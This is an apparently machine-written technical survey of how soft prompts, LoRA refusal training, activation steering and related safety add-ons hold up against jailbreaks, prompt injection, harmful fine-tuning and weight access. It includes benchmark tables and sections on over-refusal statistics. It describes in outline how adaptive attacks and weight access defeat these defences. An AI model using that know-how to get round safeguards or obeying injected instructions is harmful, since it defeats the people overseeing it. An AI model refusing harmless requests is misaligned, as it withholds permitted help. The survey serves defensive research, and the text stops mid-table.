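# How well lightweight safety interventions for language models withstand adversarial users

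## How lightweight safety interventions work and who attacks them

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it again to act as an assistant and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. People keep finding ways to word harmful requests so that the model answers them anyway. Researchers call an input written for this purpose a jailbreak.

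A lightweight safety intervention is a small addition to a finished model that is meant to make its refusals more reliable. One kind is a soft prompt, a short sequence of trained numbers that the developer places before the user's text. Another is an adapter, a small trained module attached to the model; the most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A third is activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs. Soft prompts and adapters are called parameter-efficient because they train only a small set of added parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning is a heavier alternative that trains the model further and may change every weight.

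Developers like the lightweight methods because they take few resources to make and are easy to swap or adjust. Methods this small may not withstand people who are trying to defeat them, and much depends on which parts of the system those people can access.

### Where each intervention acts

Most language models are transformers. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table that covers the model's whole vocabulary. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by large grids of numbers, mixes information between positions in the text, and passes the resulting vectors to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

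A model's weights are the grids of numbers set during training, and afterwards they are the same for every user and every message. Its activations are the vectors that pass between the layers, which the model computes afresh for each input. A developer can intervene on the input vectors, the weights, or the activations.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights at once. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) describes it as starting from the trained weights and repeatedly adjusting them to make the desired outputs more probable, so the total change contains as many numbers as the model itself. For safety, the desired outputs include refusals of harmful requests. The result is a new model with no identifiable safety component.

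A soft prompt leaves the weights alone and acts on the input. An ordinary written instruction placed ahead of the user's message also acts there, but its author can choose only among the embeddings of real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped that restriction and let training choose the vectors directly. The model then receives

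$$[t; x]$$

where $x$ holds the embeddings of the user's $n$ tokens, one per row, $t$ holds the $p$ trained vectors of the soft prompt, and the semicolon means that the rows of $t$ sit on top of the rows of $x$. The model processes all $p + n$ rows as if they were text. During training, an algorithm works out how each number in $t$ should change to improve the output, and changes only those numbers. The vectors that come out match no actual words, and Lester and colleagues could make little sense of them by looking up the nearest tokens. Their experiments concerned language-understanding tasks and had nothing to do with safety. On those tasks soft prompts lagged behind full fine-tuning in small models and caught up with it in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

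LoRA changes the weights, though only in a restricted way. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Full fine-tuning could add any matrix of that size to it. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change needed for a new task is usually much simpler than that, and they wrote it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, which the developer sets far below $d$ and $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. Because the update is divided by $r$, the developer doesn't have to retune the other training settings when the rank changes. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ while $W$ stays frozen. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough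 for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, where the matrices had a full rank of 12,288. A LoRA on every matrix with $r$ as large as the full rank could express roughly any change that full fine-tuning could.

After training, the developer can use the adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it, which means computing $W'$ once and storing it in place of $W$. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and its file looks like any other model's. The second is to keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file and add their contribution each time the model runs. This takes some extra computation, but it lets a provider swap adapters, change their strength, or apply them only to some requests. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that merging is impractical for a provider that serves many different adapters from one model. Anyone who still has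 $A$ and $B$ can undo a merge by subtracting the same product from $W'$ to recover $W$.

Activation steering leaves both the input and the weights as they are. At a chosen layer, the software adds a vector to the activations as they go by:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation at one position in the text, $v$ is the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as $h$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength (not the same quantity as LoRA's $\alpha$). One common choice of $v$ for safety is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers run the model on a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, average the activations for each batch, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This method requires no training, but Wu and colleagues train $v$ instead.

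The strength of the added vector must be chosen carefully. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had to try a range of strengths for the refusal direction and settled on 0.3. By contrast, the vectors they trained had a natural setting of 1, the strength used in training. They also tested a version with a gate, a component that uses the input to control whether, or how strongly, an intervention acts. Their gate varies the amount added at each position according to the activation there, and can reduce it to zero.

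Steering is closer to changing the weights than it looks from the formulas. Wu and colleagues compare a steering vector to a trained bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. A developer who always adds the same $v$ at the same strength could store it in the model as a bias. If the steering is gated or its strength changes between conversations, it has to remain a separate step outside the model.

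### Three kinds of attacker

In most published tests, the attacker can only send messages. The attacker controls only $x$ and cannot read or edit the soft prompt, the adapter or the steering vector. This restriction gives less protection than it seems to, because the attacker's text can still influence how each intervention affects the model. A soft prompt begins the sequence, but the attacker writes the rest. An adapter's contribution depends on the activations it receives, which depend on the attacker's text. A steering vector shifts an activation that the same text has already shaped, so a message that moves the activation far enough the other way might offset the shift.

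Attackers who send messages to a model differ in how much of its output they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes those who see only the finished text from those who also see the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. Attackers can use these probabilities to tell when a reworded request came closer to succeeding, even though the model still refused.

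Some users can also fine-tune the model through a provider's service. They upload training examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and they then send messages to the customised model. Users can change the weights this way without seeing them, so they can directly alter any safety behaviour that full fine-tuning or a merged adapter has stored there. They can also damage it unintentionally. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, including with LoRA, can weaken a model's refusals.

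This customer cannot change a soft prompt, a separate adapter or a steering step kept in the provider's serving software, and the provider can apply it after the customer's training has finished. But the provider fitted it to the model as it was before that training, so a refusal direction measured on the old activations may be less useful in the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI is closing this route. Its *Deprecations* page dates the notice to customers to 7 May 2026. According to an email quoted on the company's forum under the heading *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers train models on their own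 data with a few lines of code, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers training for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. If a model is open, a malicious customer can download the weights and so has little reason to use a service that might screen the training data.

An attacker who holds the weights can change any part of the system. They can delete the file that contains a soft prompt or separate adapter, and leave out the line of code that applies steering. Undoing a merged adapter takes slightly more effort. If the developer also published the original model, the attacker can use that instead; if not, they can fine-tune the merged model until it stops refusing. Holding the weights also makes ordinary jailbreaks easier to find, because the attacker can compute how each change to the input would affect the output and test candidates without being monitored.

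An intervention in the serving software protects a model only while the defender runs the model. Lowet and Kurzeja acknowledge this limit by addressing their method to defenders who control inference, the running of the model. A developer who releases weights to the public can include refusals only by building them into the weights.

### Measuring attacks and refusals

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

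$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the attack prompts aimed at a harmful behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to each, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. HarmBench itself is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, with fixed rules for generating and judging answers. The rules matter more than one might expect. Mazeika and colleagues found that merely letting the model write longer or shorter answers could move the rates in earlier tests by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

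The choice of judge matters even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which translated each request into a language that is rare in training data, ranked first with a score of 96.0% when the judge was a simple search for refusal phrases. It fell to last, with 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 final answers from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

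Their stricter judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts with a method for grading how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, define the grade as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

with each quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a refusal and a vacuous answer both score zero. They compared judges with the ratings of five people on 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average on that scale, and the StrongREJECT grader by 0.01. Part of the reason is that many jailbreaks make the model less competent as well as more willing. An old result based on phrase matching can thus make an attack look far stronger than it was, and a defence that stops such an attack has stopped less than it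 appears to.

Repeated tries, by contrast, make an attack more likely to succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, at least one of ninety tries succeeds about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a model from 2023, using 50 plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreak. When they asked each request once, none of their judges counted any answer as a success. When they asked each request 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The 50% is rough, because the model is old and small and nobody had checked that judge against human ratings. Still, one refusal does not show that the next try will fail.

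Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, with the same definition of success and under the same conditions, including the number of tries. They exclude attacks through fine-tuning or weight access from their analysis because these need a different set-up. A 5% rate against people sending messages therefore can't be compared directly with a 90% rate against people retraining the model.

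Evaluators must also decide which attacks to count. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts prepared without regard to the defence being tested, whereas an attacker revises an adaptive attack to suit that defence. Static sets are easy to run and repeat, and a high success rate on one is strong evidence that a defence is weak. A low rate is only weak evidence of robustness, because the prompts predate the defence, its developers may have trained it on those prompts or similar ones, and a real attacker who meets a refusal will try something else. Nasr and colleagues also object to the common practice of running a general-purpose automated attack on a small computing budget without adjusting it to the defence. When they adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the original evaluations had found rates near zero for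 the majority.

A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over several messages in a conversation, so that no single message has to look alarming. Unlike many single messages sent in separate conversations, it makes the model's earlier answers part of the input. Tests built from single prompts don't measure how well an intervention withstands this kind of attack.

A defence that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero against attackers who can only send messages, but it would make the model useless. Tests of a defence therefore also have to measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The largest Llama 2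 chat model, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability, a separate problem called the safety tax.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 training examples divided among harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes of each. Its test set has about 2,000 jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them. The paper compares a model trained on only the harmful examples with one trained on all four types. The test jailbreaks succeeded 0.2% of the time against the harmful-only model and 1.7% against the other, but the harmful-only model refused 54.4% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on all four types.

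## Soft prompts and optimised safety prompts

The simplest lightweight intervention is a written safety instruction that the developer puts before the user's message. Its effect varies widely with the wording and the model. According to *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), an early Mistral model with one short safety instruction still complied with 55% of harmful requests, while models with heavy safety training, such as Llama 2, could become so sensitive that they refused harmless ones. Developers have to refine the wording mostly by trial and error. In 2024 several groups instead used optimisation algorithms to search for better prompts.

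### Training a safety prompt

A developer who trains a soft prompt for safety needs two sets of examples: harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Training then adjusts the soft prompt $t$ to lower a number called the loss, which in its common form is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p(y \mid [t;x])\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log p(y \mid [t;x])\big]$$

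Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the desired answer, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives that answer when the soft prompt precedes the request. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. Each term is small when the desired answers are likely, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each kind of example counts.

Without the second term, a prompt that made the model refuse everything would be a perfect solution. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. With a one-sentence written instruction, the model complied with 13.8% of harmful requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. The researchers optimised the instruction with Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a 2024 method, and varied the weight on the harmless examples. At a weight of zero, compliance with harmful requests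 fell to 0.2%, but refusal of harmless ones rose to 61.5%. At a weight of 5, the two rates were 8.9% and 10.7%, both lower than with the written instruction.

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding* introduced DRO, whose loss uses the activation in the model's top layer at the last token of the input, whereas the loss above trains towards particular answers. The developer starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt, runs harmful and harmless requests with and without it, and finds the four dimensions along which the activations vary most. The developer then fits a small classifier, $f$, within those dimensions, and its score predicts whether the model will refuse. The direction in which the score rises serves as the refusal direction, although it comes from a classifier and not from subtracting averages.

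Written safety prompts turned out to push harmful and harmless requests alike towards refusal. DRO trains the prompt to push them apart. If $h_0$ is the activation with the original written prompt and $h_t$ the activation with the trained one, the loss for a single request is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(f(h_t) - f(h_0)\big) + \gamma R & \text{if the request is harmful}\\ -\log \sigma\big(f(h_0) - f(h_t)\big) + \gamma R & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

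where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A harmful request thus lowers the loss by moving towards refusal, and a harmless one by moving away from it. The term $R$ is the squared distance that the activation moves outside the four chosen dimensions. It discourages the prompt from disturbing whatever else the activation encodes, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly.

Two methods search for real tokens instead of free vectors. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), from *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024), produces a prefix. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), from *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), produces a suffix. Both alternate between improving an attack and improving the defence against it, so that the defence isn't fitted only to a fixed list of jailbreaks. Because the result is text,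 a developer can use it with a model that accepts only text, whereas a soft prompt requires access to the embeddings.

PAT's training includes harmless prompts with helpful answers. Dherin and colleagues point out that RPO has no term to limit refusals of harmless requests. RPO optimised its suffix on Llama 2 over 500 steps, using 25 harmful instructions. Besides static attacks, its original evaluation reran two automated attacks against the defence. One searched for tokens, and the other used a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. But Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO with stronger adaptive attacks.

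### A vector computed for each request

DRO, PAT and RPO each produce one prompt and use it for every request. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is their main weakness and proposes DDPO, which computes a new vector for each request and inserts it partway through the model.

The developer first chooses a layer. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activation at the last token of each request, at every layer. They then compare each harmful activation $u$ with each harmless activation $v$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The chosen layer is the one where the average similarity is lowest:

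$$N = \arg\min_{l}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\big[\cos(u_l, v_l)\big]$$

In all five models that Obidov and colleagues examined, similarity was high in the early layers, reached its lowest point between 62% and 81% of the way through the model, and then rose again.

The software adds an empty position after the user's text and masks it so that the early layers ignore it. At layer $N$, a small two-layer neural network takes the activation at the user's last token and outputs a vector of the same size. The software writes this vector into the empty position and removes the mask. From the next layer on, the model processes this position like any other and can use it when computing the answer. The network runs once per request, and the same vector stays in place until the answer is complete.

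Training changes only this network, using the two-part loss for refusals and helpful answers. The network has 512 hidden units, or about 4.2 million weights for a model like Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. DDPO still resembles a soft prompt, since its vector occupies its own position and isn't added to an existing activation. But the vector depends on the request, so the network can also work much like a gate.

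The tests used five open models and nine kinds of attack, including plainly worded harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and strings found by automated search. Obidov and colleagues trained DDPO on 50 jailbreaks of just two kinds and tested it on 230 new prompts of each kind. The table gives attack success rates averaged across all nine kinds of attack. The "fixed vector" column comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes.

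| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | Fixed vector | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% |

The older methods did best on models that already refused most attacks. On OpenChat, which had little resistance of its own, DRO lowered the average from 71.2% to 62.9%, while DDPO lowered it to 1.0%. RPO appears strong on Vicuna, but the model then answered only 11.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With DDPO, the five models answered 93% to 98% of these prompts.

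The older methods also did badly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On Llama 3, they cut the score from 65.5% to between 43% and 48%, while DDPO cut it to 63.5%. That is a surprisingly large loss from a short piece of added text. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because Obidov and colleagues do not describe how they tuned the older methods for these models.

### What the fixed vector shows

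For the ablation, Obidov and colleagues removed the small network and trained a single vector directly, using the same insertion layer and training data. On three of the five models, attacks then succeeded more often than with no defence. The average attack success rate was 79.3% on OpenChat, compared with 71.2% undefended, and 12.3% on Llama 3, compared with 6.8%.

On those same three models, the fixed vector also raised the share of harmless prompts answered, to 99.0% on OpenChat and 98.6% on Llama 3. On DeepSeek both rates fell, and on Llama 2 neither changed much. So the vector seems to have changed how willing each model was to answer in general, without helping it tell jailbreaks from harmless requests.

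This is a warning about fixed prompts, but it doesn't show that they all fail this way. A fixed prompt's effect can still vary with the request because the model processes the two together. DRO relies on this. It reduced successful attacks on DeepSeek and OpenChat while slightly increasing the share of harmless prompts they answered. DRO uses many vectors and acts from the first layer, whereas the ablation used one vector, available only to about the last third of the layers. The ablation also removed the dependence on the request and, at the same time, cut the number of trained values from millions to a few thousand. Obidov and colleagues tried 5 and 10 vectors with DDPO and found no consistent gain, but they report no such test for the fixed version.

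The comparison with the undefended models is also less exact than it looks. Many of the undefended percentages do not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 230, so they probably come from a different set of prompts. That difference could partly explain a gap of 5 or 8 points, but not the gap between 79.3% and 1.0%.

Obidov and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they report no test that optimised the attacks again with DDPO in place, so the 1.0% on OpenChat is best read as a result against static attacks. It is also narrower evidence of generalisation than "seven unseen attacks" suggests, because five of the seven search for token strings using the model's gradients (calculations of how each change to the input would affect the output), as one of the two training attacks did. The paper also does not say what judged the answers.

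An obvious target for an adaptive attacker is the small network's only input, the activation at the user's last token. If a harmful request were worded so that this activation resembled those of harmless requests, the network might produce a vector that makes the model more likely to help. Someone with the weights could search for such wording directly. Nobody appears to have tried, so DDPO's robustness to adaptive attacks is unknown.

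### DefensiveTokens and prompt injection

One fixed soft prompt has been tested against attackers who knew it exactly, but it defends against prompt injection rather than adversarial users. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The model should ignore those instructions and continue the user's task rather than refuse it.

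Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, to defend against prompt injection and placed them at the very start of the input. They used the loss given earlier, without separate weights.

They began with 51,000 ordinary instructions, left half unchanged and added an injection to the rest. For the desired answer $y$, they used the undefended model's response to the instruction without an injection. The unchanged half trains the soft prompt to preserve normal behaviour, as harmless requests do in refusal training. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave out the five vectors and get the original model back.

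The defence blocked static injections about as well as methods that change the model's weights. On the largest benchmark, with 31,000 cases, injections succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rate was between 0.20% and 0.51% for versions trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and above 11% with written warnings.

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker the model's weights and the five vectors, and used an automated search to optimise each injection against them. The optimised injections succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, down from 95.2% without a defence, with rates ranging from 24.6% on Llama 3.1 to 73.6% on Qwen 2.5. Static injections had succeeded less than 2% of the time on the same benchmark. With the same training data and loss, the average attack success rate was about 38% for LoRA and about 29% for full fine-tuning. The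 soft prompt was therefore the weakest of the three defences, but attacks often succeeded against all of them.

Other defences against prompt injection show a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model, and found an average success rate of 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive attackers could only observe outcomes and try again. However, they worked on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, which may have widened the gap.

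The fixed vector failed in the DDPO ablation, but the DefensiveTokens experiments show that one can be very effective, at least against static injections. On Llama 3.1, a single trained vector at the start of the input cut the injections' success rate from 69.2% to 0.5%. On Falcon 3, one vector left the rate at 70.2%, five lowered it to 4.8% and twenty to 0.5%. When Chen and colleagues moved the five vectors to the end of the input, no injections succeeded, but the model's score on a test of answer quality fell from 28.5 to 5.1.

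The trained vectors were far larger than the embeddings of real words. Chen and colleagues added up the absolute values of each vector's entries and got an average of 4,332, compared with 34 for the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. Vectors that started training from random values also worked better than those that started from written text. A developer could hardly find a phrase with the same effect, which helps explain why written warnings did so much worse.

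Chen and colleagues state that DefensiveTokens do not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. A later independent test suggests that they can also give weak protection against unfamiliar kinds of injection. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarise the consensus of small groups on British policy questions. In each test, one participant's opinion was an injection meant to swing the result.

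Without a defence, the injection changed the position of the summary in 57.9% of cases. It still did so in 46% to 47% of cases when the model had 20 DefensiveTokens and additional training to prefer correct summaries over manipulated ones. SecAlign++, a method that trains the model to resist injections, performed about equally well. Even these static attacks, which used readable injections prepared in advance, often succeeded.

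The task is harder than the original benchmarks because an injection sits among genuine opinions that the model is supposed to take into account. Gudiño-Rosero also found that models were poor at identifying which side had a majority, so some of the changes may be counting errors. The best defence in the thesis combined an injection filter, structured summaries of the opinions and training to count positions explicitly, and it reduced the rate to 20.2%.

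### Safety instructions as continuous vectors

Work in 2026 has returned to the older aim of improving a safety instruction by treating its embeddings as adjustable numbers. Dherin and colleagues built their own method around a measure of how strongly an instruction affects a given request. Let $a_0$ be an activation at the last token of the request without the instruction, and $a_1$ the same activation with it. The measure is

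$$\lambda = \frac{\langle a_1, a_0\rangle}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert a_1\rVert}{\lVert a_0\rVert}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two activations. In their experiments the angle stayed small, so a value near 1 meant that the instruction changed little. The name "safety operator" comes from a mathematical equivalence: adding the instruction has the same effect on that part of the layer as multiplying its weights by a certain matrix, and $\lambda$ is the only eigenvalue of that matrix (the factor by which it stretches a particular direction) that can differ from 1.

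The training loss rewards a large $\lambda$ on harmful requests and penalises any departure from 1 on harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\lambda^2\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-\lambda^2)^2\big]$$

Unlike DRO, this method needs no separate classifier. The weight $\rho$ sets the balance between safety and over-refusal. When $\rho$ was 5 or less, compliance with harmful requests fell below 2%, but the model refused more than half of the harmless ones. When $\rho$ was 1,000 or more, the model behaved much as it did with the original instruction. The best soft prompt, at $\rho = 10$, cut compliance with harmful requests from 13.8% to 10.0% and over-refusal from 19.6% to 15.6%.

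Those gains were smaller than DRO's in the same experiment but more dependable. Dherin and colleagues saved many versions of each prompt during training, picked those that beat the written instruction on both measures, and retested them on new requests. Ten of the 11 versions from their method still beat the instruction on both, compared with 88 of the 137 from DRO.

Neither figure is a good guide to how the prompts handle requests from a different source. On AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, all 11 versions still did better than the written instruction. On XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, all 11 did worse. The model refused 44.1% of safe prompts with the written instruction and 52.9% with the median trained version. Training on harmless examples had reduced refusals of similar requests, but not of the safe prompts in XSTest. Training more vectors made overfitting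 worse. With an instruction of about 380 tokens, six of the eight versions that Dherin and colleagues retested raised over-refusal by 17 to 45 percentage points. They ran no jailbreaks in any of these tests, so the results apply only to plainly worded requests.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, do without a trained prompt and adjust the embeddings of each user's message while the system is running. The model first writes an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it for 13 kinds of harm. The method takes the highest of these scores, $\Phi(X)$, where $X$ holds the message's embeddings. It then adds small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings, generates and scores an answer for each, and estimates which way to move:

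$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of random changes and $\mu$ is their size. The method takes a step against $g$, keeps the new embeddings close to the originals, and repeats until the score falls below 0.1, or for at most ten steps.

Saglam and Kalogerias's method adjusts token embeddings to lower the harm scores that a moderation service gives the model's answer. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, it removed nearly all the answers that the service had flagged, usually within two steps. The test prompts included 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 400 direct requests from HarmBench. The changes were small enough that every adjusted embedding was still closest to its original token. Because the method responds to the answer, it does not have to detect a jailbreak in advance. But it generates several extra answers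 at every step, and a provider that already has a harm score could withhold the answer instead. Saglam and Kalogerias also measured success with the same moderation scores that their method minimises, so a harmful answer that the service failed to flag would have counted as safe.

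## Refusal training with LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Unlike a soft prompt, refusal training changes a model's weights, using harmful requests paired with the refusals the model should give. The supervised form uses the same kind of loss as a safety soft prompt, one that falls as the desired answers become more likely. Full fine-tuning may change every weight to lower this loss, while LoRA changes only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. As with soft prompts, developers often add harmless requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal.

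Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses two answers to each request $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. For safety training, these are a safe answer and a harmful one. The loss for one request is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new model to the original. DPO rewards the model for making the safe answer more likely relative to the harmful one, whereas supervised training rewards it for reproducing the refusal. Both work on the model's answers, unlike circuit breakers, which target its internal representations.

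### Why a small update might be enough

The argument for LoRA starts from evidence that refusal involves few dimensions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites earlier findings that a single direction in the activations can control whether a model refuses, and that the weights most important for safety tend to lie in a low-rank subspace (a small set of directions and their combinations).

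A LoRA of rank one seems well suited to such a task. With $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the update turns an incoming activation $h$ into

$$BAh = b\,(a \cdot h)$$

up to the scaling constant. The adapter measures how far $h$ points along $a$, then adds that much of $b$ to the output. If $a$ picks out harmful requests and $b$ points towards refusal, the adapter pushes the model to refuse when a request looks harmful and does little otherwise.

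Full fine-tuning makes a much more complicated change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the weights of a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters to refuse, and measured the stable rank of the change to each weight matrix:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values in decreasing order, which measure the strength of the change along each of its main directions. The stable rank is 1 if the whole change lies along one direction. In most layers it was between about 40 and 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that much of this change does nothing for safety and disturbs the model's other abilities.

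*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the main directions in which safety training changes a model's weights are not specific to safety. The researchers identified these directions in five small Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers. Directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful behaviour than for maths. Instead, keeping only the part of each update that lay in these directions strengthened both maths performance and harmful behaviour more than keeping the part in random directions. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers weakened both. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations.

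A low-rank update could be enough to make a model refuse, because a few directions can control refusal. But those directions can also serve other purposes, so a developer can't assume that LoRA will change only directions used for safety and leave everything else intact.

### Three chat models trained both ways

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three existing chat models. The safety data was SafeEdit's training set, which contains about 4,000 harmful requests presented in 15 kinds of jailbreak. Each example included a safe answer written by GPT-4 and an unsafe answer for use in DPO. The LoRA runs used only this data, while full fine-tuning used either this data alone or a mixture with 12,000 general examples.

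The table shows how often static jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded and how well each model did on MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to label answers as safe or unsafe, judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks | Qwen2.5 7B: maths | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: maths | Mistral 7B: attacks | Mistral 7B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
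| None (original model) | 40.1% | 71.2 | 18.3% | 45.8 | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Refusal, LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 70.2 | 0.45% | 45.6 | 7.2% | 12.6 |
| Refusal, full, safety data | 0.05% | 60.4 | 0.05% | 32.6 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Refusal, full, mixed data | 16.3% | 61.4 | 15.3% | 42.0 | 29.4% | 14.4 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.4% | 71.6 | 11.2% | 46.2 | 40.0% | 11.8 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 16.0% | 66.4 | 6.5% | 45.8 | 0.05% | 0.6 |
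| DPO, full, mixed data | 30.0% | 69.2 | 21.2% | 47.4 | 37.2% | 11.4 |

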